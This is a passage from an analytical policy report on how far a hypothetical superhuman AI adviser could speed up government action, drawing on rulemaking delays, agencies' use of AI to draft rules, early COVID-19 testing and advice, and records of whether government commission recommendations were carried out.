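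Pierce's first point is good, and OSHA's 54 months before the proposal support it. But he also applied the EPA's ratio to the Interior Department and suggested that most of its rules really took six to eight years. This seems unlikely, because an agency doesn't need years of research to regulate signs in a park. He admitted that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of high-stakes rules. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* later put the average for economically significant rules at 2.4 years, rising to 3.8 for those completed in 2016. Public Citizen campaigns for stronger regulation and has an interest in publicizing delay, but even its average is much shorter than OSHA's.

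The claim that legal procedure paralyzes rulemaking is wrong about ordinary rules but partly right about the kind of rule the refit would need. Neither side could count the rules that agencies never proposed because they expected a long fight, and in such cases an agency would ignore the AI's advice.

### How much time AI could save

Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the total time by a factor of s. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

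1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

Speeding up one step of a process can save no more time than that step takes, a limit computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If a rule takes 48 months and drafting takes 12 of them, drafting ten times as fast cuts the total to about 37 months. Even if drafting took no time, the rule would still take 36 months, a saving of only a quarter.

The formula also helps explain why shortening White House review achieves little. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) found that formal review took up an average of 5.8% of the time for economically significant rules. Halving it would save about 3%. (Agencies may also hold back or rewrite rules because they expect trouble from the White House, and that delay doesn't appear in the figure.)

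An AI could do much more than draft. In the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 full-time staff, instead of the usual five, on a rule about ergonomics, meaning injuries from heavy, repetitive or awkward work. It finished the rule within a year of proposing it, compared with an average of 39 months. This suggests that much of the delay comes from a shortage of labour, which AI could relieve. If AI helped OSHA do the work before a proposal in 6 months and the work after it in 12, a standard would take 18 months instead of 93. That is still longer than the AI's schedule for the whole refit. Finishing a rule quickly also doesn't ensure that it lasts, since Congress overturned the ergonomics rule a few months later.

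Better reasoning might save more time than faster drafting. Pierce once estimated that courts strike down about half of the rules they review. Suppose every attempt takes 48 months, opponents always sue, and the agency starts again after each defeat. With a 50% chance of surviving, a rule needs two attempts on average, or 96 months. If the AI's rulemaking record raised that chance to 90%, the average would fall to about 53 months, a saving of 43 months. Instant drafting at the old odds would save 24. Pierce's estimate is probably too high for ordinary rules, and some judges may object to a rule's purpose whatever the record contains.

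### What agencies have done with AI

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to use Google's Gemini to write rules. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. At a demonstration the previous month, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. One employee recalled that its sample seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not yet published it.

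Agencies have also used AI to choose which regulations to repeal. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then associated with Elon Musk, proposed using AI to eliminate half of federal regulations. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) reports that the Treasury has a tool that identifies rules for repeal and drafts the documents, and that other agencies are building tools to sort public comments.

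Ascher thinks agencies should produce no more AI text than their staff can properly review, and should avoid using AI for tasks where checking the answer takes as long as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check an AI's conclusion that a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check that it fits every relevant decision. Sorting comments may be another such task, although an agency could test the AI on old comments its staff have already analysed. Ascher's worries about factual mistakes wouldn't apply to the superhuman AI assumed here, but officials would still need time to review its work. The Transportation Department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, by the time it announced its plan to employees.

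People outside the agencies usually can't tell which rules AI helped to write, because agencies don't disclose their use of AI in particular rules, as the law professor Bridget Dooling points out in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Courts generally presume that officials have done their jobs properly, so someone who suspects that no official thought a rule through has little evidence to show a judge. New guidance also leaves some AI material out of the records that agencies must keep, as Graham reported in August in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026).

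Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help but wants people to make the policy decisions. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules made with AI. Opponents can challenge a badly reasoned rule without knowing who wrote it, so secrecy about authorship is a bigger problem when the reasoning looks excellent but no official has considered it.

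### Comments written by AI

Companies and campaigners can also use AI to write comments, which could lengthen the process while agencies' own AI shortens it. The number of comments alone may not matter much, because agencies have to answer only those that raise material points, as Yackee and Yackee note, and they can answer similar ones together. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The commission still completed the repeal about seven months after proposing it.

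An AI that found hundreds of new, relevant objections would create more work. Suppose a proposal attracts 300 material points and staff need two and a half hours to answer each. Five people each working 150 hours a month would finish in one month. If AI-written comments raised ten times as many points, the same staff would need ten months. If the agency's AI drafted the answers and staff spent only half an hour checking each one, they would need two months, which is still twice as long as before the AI-written comments.

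There is little evidence on how often this happens. Some of the extra objections would also be useful. For example, a builder's AI might notice that the refit's fans would overload the wiring in older schools. The agency could save the two months by letting its AI check its own answers, but then no official would have read the objections, and a court could still overturn the rule if the AI had missed an important one.

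### Lawful short cuts

An agency may skip the proposal and comments for "good cause", meaning that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that 128 of the 1,177 major rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025 had no prior proposal. Of these, 116 were interim final rules, which an agency issues first and normally opens to comment afterwards. By then, people may already have spent money on complying, and officials may be reluctant to reverse themselves. Only 66% of the 128 rules reported their economic effects.

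The other 12 were direct final rules, a method meant mainly for uncontroversial changes. The agency must withdraw such a rule if it receives an adverse comment, so this method would not work for the refit. Congress can also exempt a rule from the usual procedure, as it did for emergency loans to small businesses in 2020, but the exemption itself would have to get past all the veto points in Congress.

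OSHA can issue an emergency standard that takes effect at once, though it must replace it with a permanent one within six months. It has to show that workers face "grave danger" and that the emergency standard is necessary. OSHA issued nine such standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked five of them at least in part. In the last of these cases, OSHA had estimated that six months of stricter asbestos limits would prevent at least 80 deaths. The court found the projection too uncertain. Judges might treat an AI's forecast of sick days in the same way, even if it was correct, because they would have no quick way to check it. OSHA didn't use the power again until the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Supreme Court blocked its rule requiring vaccination or testing at large employers. (Other agencies have emergency powers of their own, such as the one regulators used to authorize virus tests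 in 2020.)

In an October 2025 memo, the White House told agencies to use good cause more freely when repealing rules they considered plainly unlawful, and limited its own review of such repeals to 14 days. The law firm Epstein Becker Green noted that the White House also complained of "ossification" in the memo. Another law firm, Beveridge & Diamond, expected the approach to cause more lawsuits, in *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*. Courts were already repeatedly blocking the administration's proposals, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*. The memo would not help the refit, which needs a new rule rather than a repeal.

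England's procedure is much lighter. A minister can change the ventilation standards for new buildings through a regulation that becomes law unless Parliament rejects it within 40 days, and the House of Commons last rejected one of this type in 1979. By convention, the minister gives Parliament at least 21 days' notice before the regulation takes effect. The minister must consult before making the regulation, but the law sets no length for this, and courts don't expect a published answer to every material objection. Yet the government's last revision of the ventilation standards for new homes took 32 months, from the start of consultation in October 2019 until the changes took effect in June 2022. The pandemic began during that time, and builders had six months to prepare after the government published the new standards. Even so, the procedure allows a minister to act in a small fraction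 of 32 months.

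## Public health agencies in the first months of COVID-19

In an emergency, governments can waive much of the procedure normally required to make a rule. Many people also expect a crisis to make officials drop their routines and listen to outsiders. Even Allison's Model II, which describes organizations as mostly repeating what they have done before, makes an exception for disasters. The first months of COVID-19 are a good test of that expectation because many governments faced the same new virus at once and outside experts offered them extensive advice.

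### The American test and its faulty component

Two American agencies controlled early testing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually develops the first test for a new disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which tests laboratories may use on patients. In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorize a test on less evidence than usual if it is reasonable to believe the test may work.

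The FDA authorized the CDC's test on 4 February 2020, a day after receiving the complete application. The CDC began sending kits to public health laboratories on 5 February. Ten laboratories had reported a fault by 10 February, and 26 had by 12 February, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022).

The test looked for three stretches of the virus's genetic code, called N1, N2 and N3. For each stretch, short pieces of DNA called primers started the copying, and another piece, the probe, glowed as copies built up. Tubes containing only water should have stayed dark, but *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found that 97% of them glowed for N3 in the original kits. The N3 probe and one of its primers had stuck to each other, which set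 off copying without any virus. Contamination at the CDC also caused a false N1 signal in 2% of the water samples.

The CDC had included N3 in case the virus mutated. *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel* reports a reanalysis of 2,437 specimens without N3, in which every positive and negative result stayed the same. A spare component had therefore kept most public laboratories from testing. Lee and colleagues ran the N3 design through ordinary laboratory software, which predicted that the pieces would stick together. A superhuman adviser would surely have noticed this in January, and the scientist in charge could have dropped N3 without asking another agency to change its rules.

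HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) describes how the CDC came to ship faulty test kits. The CDC gave the work to a laboratory that studied related viruses but had only two or three scientists and no procedure for making test kits. The CDC's influenza laboratory made a test every year, but its procedures were specific to influenza. The lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. Staff worked from four different versions of the quality control procedures, and the CDC shipped the kits before finishing the checks. Some of the CDC's routines had lapsed during the crisis, including ones that might have caught the fault.

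### Why other laboratories waited

Before the government declared an emergency, the FDA had mostly let hospital laboratories use tests they designed themselves. After the declaration, it expected these laboratories to get authorization first. Applicants needed virus samples to check their tests, and few could get any. Until February 2020, the FDA also required applications on paper.

On 21 February the CDC told the FDA that only seven public health laboratories were using its test, not the dozens the FDA had assumed, but assured it that these seven and the CDC's own laboratories could meet the country's needs. Three days later the public health laboratories' association asked the FDA to let some members use their own tests. On 26 February the FDA let laboratories run the CDC test without its N3 component. On 29 February it let qualified laboratories start testing at once and apply for authorization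 within 15 business days.

The FDA changed its policy five days after the association's letter, far faster than ordinary rulemaking. But the change came 25 days after the agency had authorized the CDC's test. If infections doubled every five days, they would have increased 32-fold in that time.

The FDA had good reason to be cautious. It later analysed 125 applications for tests that laboratories had developed themselves, and found problems with the design or validation of 82. The agency had also allowed antibody tests, which detect past infection, onto the market without review, and by November it had removed 167 of them from its list of permitted tests. Since a poor test can still be better than none, the FDA's mistake was probably to rely on a single test for so long.

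### Seattle's swabs

Researchers in Seattle had been collecting nasal swabs for a study of influenza, and could test them for the new virus. The New York Times' *‘It’s Just Everywhere Already’* (2020) reported that the study's leader, Helen Chu, asked state and federal officials for permission to do this, and that they repeatedly refused. According to an extract in Hot Air's *How red tape and bureaucracy hampered coronavirus testing* (2020), the researchers began testing without approval on 25 February. Two days later, by the University of Washington's account, they found a positive sample. It came from a local teenager who had not travelled recently, which meant the virus was already spreading in the area.

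Officials objected that participants had not agreed to this use of their swabs and that the researchers' laboratories were not certified for clinical work. InnovATEBIO's *Now playing in Seattle* says the study's ethics board had decided it would be unethical not to test and report results in an emergency. But the board had no power over certification, and in early March state regulators told the researchers to stop. The study later resumed testing, but for a time it still could not diagnose anyone.

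Each organization was following a routine that had seemed sensible before the pandemic.

| Who | Routine | Why it had seemed sensible | Effect in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | Develop the first test itself and supply public laboratories | It usually gets samples of a new virus first | Most public laboratories had no usable test |
| FDA | Review tests before use, and deal with developers, not the laboratories using the tests | Wrong results can harm patients, and developers know their tests best | Other laboratories waited, and the FDA learned late how few were testing |
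| Officials protecting research participants | Use samples only as participants agreed | People may not join studies that ignore their wishes | The Seattle researchers lost weeks asking for permission |
| Laboratory regulators | Let only certified laboratories report results to patients | Certification reduces errors and mixed-up samples | The researchers had to stop testing |

In early February, a superhuman AI could have told all the officials that the virus was probably spreading in Seattle. Even if it had persuaded every one of them, the swabs might still not have been tested, because no single official could waive all the rules. Dropping the N3 component from the CDC's test was much easier because it concerned one laboratory's design.

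### South Korea's prepared routine

South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first case on 20 January and authorized their first test on 4 February, but what happened next in the two countries was very different.

| 2020 | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 28–29 January | The CDC is developing its test | The government invites companies to submit tests and publishes its own method |
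| 4 February | The FDA authorizes the CDC's test | Regulators authorize the first commercial kit |
| 7 February | CDC kits are reaching public laboratories | 47 medical institutions begin testing; national capacity rises from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day |
| 12 February | 26 laboratories have reported faults | Regulators authorize a second kit |
| 20–21 February | Seven public health laboratories are using the CDC's test | Testing begins of about 9,000 members of a church with an outbreak |
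| 29 February | The FDA lets qualified laboratories use their own tests before applying | Private laboratories have been testing for three weeks |

Choi's *Emergency Approval Granted for Additional COVID-19 Diagnostic Kits* reported the second authorization. By 23 March, South Korea had run 338,036 tests, about one for every 150 people.

In 2015 a traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease related to COVID-19, into South Korea, and 186 people caught it, mostly in hospitals. Private laboratories had no approved tests, so only public ones tested for the first few weeks. In response, the government created an emergency authorization for tests and set up a standing group with private experts. It first used the procedure in 2016, for MERS and Zika. Authorizing kits, recruiting private laboratories and getting them testing took about 60 days for Zika and about ten days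 for COVID-19 in 2020.

Officials worked quickly without abandoning the rules. They compared each company's kit with the government's method and required laboratories to complete training and pass a proficiency test before they could begin. They could move fast because they had already agreed who would do each task.

The United States had an emergency authorization too, and Korean experts had recommended copying it in July 2015. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* attributes the different results to the crises behind the two laws. After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress passed the American law mainly to get drugs to people after an attack. South Korea designed its law to find infected people, and it covered only medical devices such as test kits. The United States authorized COVID-19 vaccines quickly and South Korea much more slowly, according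 to the same analysis.

Two countries are too few to isolate the effect of a law. South Korea also had companies that could make the kits, and its officials feared a repeat of a recent epidemic. The United States had some prepared routines too. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA’s Work with the Tri-Agency Task Force for Emergency Diagnostics* reports that a group set up after earlier outbreaks helped laboratories use authorized tests properly. But the group could do little while the CDC's test was the only one authorized.

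### The dispute over airborne spread

The World Health Organization (WHO) advises governments on disease, so its view of how the virus spread affected what many of them did. Large droplets from a cough or sneeze fall to the ground within a metre or two, so distance and handwashing help against them. Aerosols are smaller particles that can float for hours, so people need ventilation and well-fitting masks to protect themselves. The ventilation refit would prevent far fewer infections if the virus travelled only in large droplets.

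*Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* recounts that on 11 February 2020 the WHO's director-general called the virus airborne, then apologized for using a "military word" and said he meant spread by droplets. On 28 March the WHO posted that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace how it changed its position:

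- **July 2020.** 239 scientists in 32 countries asked the WHO to revise its advice. The WHO replied that the evidence was unconvincing, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, but it came to accept that airborne spread was possible.
- **November 2020.** It promoted ventilation without explaining the change.
- **April 2021.** It said that aerosols were important, but avoided the word "airborne".
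- **December 2021.** It stated on one web page that airborne spread was important at both short and long range.

Some of this was honest disagreement. Most known infections happened between people who were close together, which fit both the droplet and aerosol theories, because aerosols, like cigarette smoke, are also thickest near the person breathing them out. Direct evidence was scarce in March 2020, and a cautious scientist could reasonably have called the question open. The WHO went further and called the claim of airborne spread misinformation.

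Jimenez and colleagues blame a habit of thought that began around 1910, when the American health official Charles Chapin persuaded his profession that diseases rarely spread through the air. For the next fifty years, specialists thought airborne spread was negligible or minor for every major respiratory disease. Jimenez and colleagues are critics of the WHO, and one of them, Lidia Morawska, helped lead the July appeal. They also acknowledge other explanations, such as the cost and shortage of better masks.

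*Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* notes that most of the experts the WHO consulted were hospital clinicians, who knew a lot about handwashing and wound care but made little use of research on how particles move through air. So the WHO had plenty of expertise but limited capacity to absorb advice based on that research.

One way to tell whether scientific disagreement or habit delayed advice is to ask whether settling the science would have changed the right advice. Suppose better ventilation would prevent 1,000 infections if airborne spread mattered and none if it didn't, and that preventing 100 would justify the cost. Ventilation would then be worth recommending if the chance that airborne spread mattered was above 10%. A scientist who put that chance at 20% and one who put it at 90% should both have recommended it. Scientific disagreement is therefore a weak explanation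 for the WHO taking until November to promote ventilation. Habit is a better one, particularly the habit of demanding strong proof before changing existing advice.

The case for recommending the best masks to the public in March 2020 is less clear, because doing so could have left hospitals without enough. An AI that was right about airborne spread might have had more influence if it had not argued the theory and had instead recommended inexpensive precautions that made sense whether or not the virus was airborne.

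### Scientific advice in Britain

British ministers consulted scientists, mainly through SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, and said that they were "following the science". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) nevertheless described the response of the country's four governments as often "too little, too late". Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports that the inquiry found all four had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020.

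Part of the problem was the advice itself. BBC News reports that key advisers admitted that they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. Until mid-March the plan was to use limited restrictions to produce a manageable wave of infections over the summer. Patrick Vallance, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, said the scientists had been wrong to think they could control the virus so precisely. Correct advice from a superhuman AI would have prevented this error.

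The Inquiry also found that the government had not given SAGE clear objectives, which better advice could not have supplied. If a minister asks how to keep hospitals from overflowing, the best answer may be to spread infections out over several months, but if the question is how to minimize deaths, it may be to suppress the virus immediately. Scientific evidence alone can't determine which aim is right, so a government that promises to follow the science may leave the choice to whoever words the question. SAGE's advice was also narrow, and no equivalent body advised on the economy. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025), the Inquiry recommended recruiting SAGE's experts more openly, which might bring in people who would question the aim as well as the method.

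The Inquiry's most disputed finding is that locking down late led to about 23,000 avoidable deaths by 1 July 2020 (Garden Court North Chambers, *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes and delayed lockdown*, 2025). The figure compares the lockdown of 23 March with a hypothetical one a week earlier. Critics object that it comes from a model and that the Inquiry judged decisions with hindsight. If infections were doubling every three and a half days, a lockdown a week earlier would have begun with a quarter as many. But many people were already staying at home before 23 March, so an earlier order would have changed their behaviour less than this suggests. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but delay seems unlikely to have helped once a lockdown was coming anyway.

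The objection about hindsight is a better defense of ministers than of the system. In early March, ministers could truthfully say that their scientists had not asked for a lockdown, and the scientists could reply that they had answered the questions ministers put to them. A superhuman adviser in SAGE's position would have needed permission to tell ministers that they were asking the wrong question.

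### What changed and what stayed

American officials eventually changed a good deal. By 11 May 2020, 245 laboratories had told the FDA they were testing under the policy of 29 February. The government also began testing antibody kits itself to decide which could stay on the market, apparently for the first time. But few commercial manufacturers used a parallel policy meant for them. The FDA could suspend its own routine but not that of insurers, and one company that did use the policy found that insurers would not pay for its test until the FDA had authorized it.

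In March 2022 the CDC set up a board to review its tests before sharing them with other laboratories. The board had to include at least three scientists who had not worked on the test. Such a review would probably have caught the N3 fault, but it would not have helped a laboratory in Seattle that had a good test and no certificate. In 2022 the HHS Office of Inspector General was still recommending work on a national testing strategy.

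In these cases, a routine prepared beforehand had more effect than advice given during the event. South Korea's routine began as advice that experts gave in the summer of 2015, when legislators were holding hearings on MERS and wanted to prevent another failure. The months after a crisis may therefore be the best time for a superhuman AI to offer a plan. Officials will tend to ask for protection against the disaster they have just had, as South Korea's lack of an emergency procedure for vaccines shows, so the AI would need to make the plan broader than they requested.

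England's working group on indoor air began meeting during the pandemic, which had given every ministry a reason to care about stale classrooms and so created an opportunity to refit their ventilation. Schools could have done the work in any later summer if the group had left behind a budget, a standard contract and a minister in charge, but it left none of them.

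## How often commission recommendations are carried out

A government commission is a rough human counterpart to a superhuman adviser. Governments appoint commissions to get advice from highly respected people outside the agencies concerned. A commission usually disbands after it reports, and its members can't give orders or spend money to carry out its recommendations.

### Seventy clearances in Oakland

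Much of the pessimism about such advice comes from a project that didn't involve a commission. In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration offered Oakland, California, about $23 million for public works, including an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal, to create jobs for minority workers. O'Toole recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* (2011) that Congress had provided the money, local people seemed to be in favour and there was little open conflict. But after several years almost nothing had happened.

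Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied the project in *Implementation* (1973) and blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". They counted some 70 clearances, which are separate occasions when someone had to agree before work could continue. If each clearance has an independent probability p of success, the probability that all 70 succeed is p⁷⁰.

| Chance of each clearance | Chance of all 70 |
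|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 in ten million |
| 95% | 2.8% |
| 99% | 49% |
| 99.9% | 93% |

On these figures, an adviser who persuaded 95% of the people involved would still nearly always fail. But 80% can't be typical, because many large federal programs have worked, and hardly any would have at that rate.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that people whose request fails usually try again. If each try has an independent 80% chance, a clearance succeeds within three tries 99.2% of the time, and all 70 clearances succeed about 57% of the time. Officials can also bundle the 70 clearances into ten packages. If each package has an 80% chance per try, all ten succeed about 11% of the time with one try each and about 92% with up to three.

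One person's agreement can also make the next person more likely to agree. Suppose the first person has a 20% chance of refusing, and each agreement cuts the next person's chance of refusing by a tenth. The project then has a 12% chance of getting every clearance, even if nobody who refuses is asked again, because by the thirtieth clearance almost nobody is willing to stop it.

Bowen's sums are optimistic because they treat repeated requests as independent, which they rarely are. An education ministry that refused to close classrooms in March will probably refuse for the same reason in May. If one refusal in ten is final, 2% of clearances can never succeed, and repeated requests cannot raise the chance of obtaining them all above 24%. Asking again also takes time. With up to three tries per clearance, each with an 80% chance of success, the average is 1.24 requests per clearance, or about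 87 in all. At a week each, one after another, they would take the ventilation refit well past its one-year deadline.

In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out policy. That criticism applies to Bowen's figures too. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted the theory to a gripping story after the fact. The arithmetic shows how much the result depends on whether refusals are final, but it can't measure how often advice succeeds.

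### The measured rates

Several people have counted what governments did with outside advice, using very different definitions of success.

| Advice | What counted as success | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 presidential commissions, Truman to Nixon | The government acted on an important recommendation | A political scientist | Roughly half of the commissions |
| 51 national security commissions, 1981–2006 | A rating of influence from 1 (none) to 5 (very large) | Members, staff and officials | Median of 2.95 |
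| 9/11 Commission, in December 2005 | A grade of A or B | The former commissioners | 13 of 41 recommendations |
| 9/11 Commission, in September 2011 | Not on a list of unfinished recommendations | A group led by the former chairs | 32 of 41 |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission, in October 2025 | A law, executive order or other definitive action | Its successor project | 29 of 82 |
| GAO's recommendations | Carried out within four years | GAO | 70–80% in most recent years |

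The first result comes from a 1975 study by Thomas Wolanin, which counted a commission as successful if at least one of its important recommendations was acted on. If a commission made ten important recommendations and each had an independent 7% chance of being acted on, the commission would have a 52% chance of success. Wolanin's finding that half of commissions succeeded could therefore be true even if the government ignored more than nine recommendations in ten.

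In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama studied every American national security commission that reported during a 26-year period. He checked whether the government had wholly or partly adopted each commission's main recommendations within two years. He also interviewed 209 people, mostly commission members, their staff and officials, and asked them to rate commissions' influence on policy. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

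The ratings can be misleading. In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Tama's book, Loch Johnson compares two commissions on intelligence and terrorism. The Bremer Commission of 2000 scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission scored lower, at 2.78, but Johnson credits it with many quiet improvements inside the intelligence agencies. He worked for that commission, so he had inside knowledge and some reason to defend it. Between two and twenty people rated each commission, with a median of six.

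By contrast, Amy Zegart found that agencies had not carried out the vast majority of proposals made by intelligence commissions in the 1990s. Tama attributes the difference partly to Zegart's stricter test, which required proposals to be implemented and not just adopted, and partly to the lack of a major crisis in that decade.

The two counts for the 9/11 Commission differ because Congress passed another law in 2007 based on the commission's advice, and because it is easier for a recommendation to count as "not unfinished" than to earn a good grade. O'Hara's later statement that the government had addressed the vast majority of the advice fits the second count far better than the first.

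Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to develop a strategy for defending the United States against cyberattacks. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) reports that the share of the commission's original recommendations that had been fully implemented rose from 22% in 2021 to 48% in 2024, then fell to 35% a year later, a drop from 39 recommendations to 29. In one reversal, the director of national intelligence closed a cyber threat intelligence centre that the previous administration had re-established on the commission's advice. Studies that track recommendations for only two years would miss this kind of failure.

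No similar yearly count seems to exist for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in 2021. The government adopted some of the commission's recommendations, including shared computing for AI researchers, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in 2024. The commission also recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, but spending has stayed far below that.

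British public inquiries have no reliable overall rate either, largely because nobody had the job of calculating one. In 2017 the Institute for Government, a London think tank, found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries since 1990. Ministers often accept a recommendation on the day an inquiry reports, but this is a poor guide to whether they will carry it out. In 2019 the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire called for personal evacuation plans for disabled residents of tall buildings. The government accepted this in principle, declined to do it in 2022, and made regulations for a more limited version in 2025, so a count would have recorded a different result at each stage.

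### Why the rates are not comparable

Those who assess whether recommendations were carried out often have an interest in the result. Ma and Montgomery's project campaigns for the recommendations it grades, which gives it reasons both to show success and to show how much remains undone. They write that more than three-quarters of the commission's 116 recommendations, including later ones, have been implemented or nearly so, but the figures in their chart add up to 68%. GAO publishes its implementation rate as a measure of its own performance.

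Partial adoption also makes it harder to count how many recommendations were carried out. The Solarium Commission recommended a national cyber director, and Congress created the post. The director can review agencies' budgets but can't make the agencies follow a single spending plan. Congress also adopted the 9/11 Commission's proposal for a director of national intelligence (DNI) but, after the Defense Department complained, withheld much of the power over budgets and staff that the commission had intended. Under a loose definition, both recommendations were adopted. In this report's terms, the government distorted both, because it created an official to coordinate agencies but left the agencies able to resist.

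Advisers also differ in what they ask for. Suppose governments carry out 80% of easy recommendations and 10% of hard ones. An adviser who makes 90 easy recommendations and 10 hard ones will have a success rate of 73%, while one who makes 10 easy and 90 hard will have a rate of 17%, even if both are equally persuasive. GAO usually addresses each recommendation to the head of one agency, who can comment on a draft before publication and nearly always has the authority to carry it out. Commissions are more likely to recommend moving authority between agencies, or to ask Congress to reorganize its own oversight, which it has repeatedly refused to do.

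GAO's 70–80% rate is probably a better guide for advice that falls within one agency's job, and the lower rates for commissions a better guide for the refit. But an adviser could raise its rate by recommending only what agencies were already willing to do.

The hardest problem is advice that the government would have followed anyway. If an agency was already planning to make 50 of 100 recommended changes and the commission persuaded it to make 10 more, the implementation rate would be 60%, though the commission would have caused only 10 of those 60 changes. The idea of a DNI goes back at least to a 1971 government report, and researchers at Stanford were campaigning for shared AI computing before the AI commission finished its work.

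Some of Tama's interviews concern changes that agencies had opposed. These are useful because officials who had lost the argument had little reason to exaggerate a commission's influence. President Bush set up the Robb-Silberman Commission in 2004, mainly to relieve political pressure after inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. It recommended putting the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism work into one service under the DNI's budget authority. The FBI's director objected. A White House adviser, Frances Townsend, asked agency heads how they would carry out each of the commission's 74 proposals and kept meeting with them to press for action. Within a year the FBI had a new national security branch. A senior FBI official agreed that this happened because the commission had prompted Bush to act.

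Bush's support meant that someone was responsible for carrying out the recommendation, and Townsend followed up on it, which makes second and third attempts possible. Few recommendations have a White House official following up on them, as Townsend did with a list of 74.

### What predicts adoption

Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, statistically tested several explanations for commissions' influence and found support for three. Commissions had more influence if the government formed them in response to a disaster or scandal, if the executive branch rather than Congress created them, and if they had a narrow mandate. Congress takes longer to appoint members, so a crisis may be over before a congressional commission reports. A narrow mandate makes it easier for members to agree and leaves them fewer groups to satisfy.

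Politicians often appoint a commission after a disaster to avoid blame, as *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance* argues from Chilean cases between 1990 and 2022. Yet on Tama's evidence, these commissions cause more reform than those they appoint in quiet times to improve policy.

Tama argues that commissions succeed mainly through political credibility, and less through expertise, because politicians take a unanimous report by respected people from both parties as a sign that a proposal is both sensible and safe to support. This is discouraging for a superhuman AI adviser, whose advantage over a commission would be its expertise. An AI might earn credibility through its record, but its endorsement wouldn't show a nervous Republican that other Republicans had already agreed.

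More than two-thirds of the commissions Tama studied were unanimous. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, Tama (2011) contrasts these with the 2010 commission on the federal debt, 12 of whose 18 members were serving in Congress. Only 11 members approved its plan, and Congress did not adopt it. But the plan would have raised taxes and cut spending, which would have been unpopular even if all 18 members had approved it.

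Persistent lobbying appears to help get recommendations carried out. The 9/11 commissioners raised private money to keep campaigning after their commission closed. Harold Brown, who led the Aspin-Brown Commission after its first chairman died, told Tama that "we didn't make a big push". But the two commissions differed in many other ways, above all because the 9/11 Commission followed the worst terrorist attack in American history. Tama found no clear evidence that shorter lists of recommendations do better, but noticed that journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful. An AI with dozens of good recommendations should therefore probably choose about five to present first.

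The evidence that supplying draft text helps is weaker still. The cyberspace and AI commissions both wrote bill language that Congress could copy, and about 25 of the cyberspace commission's recommendations went into the defence law that Congress passed at the start of 2021. But four of the cyberspace commissioners were serving in Congress and could promote the text themselves. Supplying a draft surely saves legislators' staff some work, and an AI could do it at almost no cost, but nobody seems to have measured whether it makes Congress more likely to adopt a recommendation.

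Even Tama's three main findings rest on 51 cases from one country and one policy area. A crisis pushes governments towards reform with or without a commission, and the people who rated the commissions knew what had happened afterwards. The highest-scoring commission, the 9/11 Commission, also doesn't fit two of the three findings, because Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. Another explanation for some successes, offered in *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, is that commissions often propose centralizing policy, which gives presidents more power over agencies. This may help explain why Bush was willing to overrule the FBI.

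### The homeland security proposal

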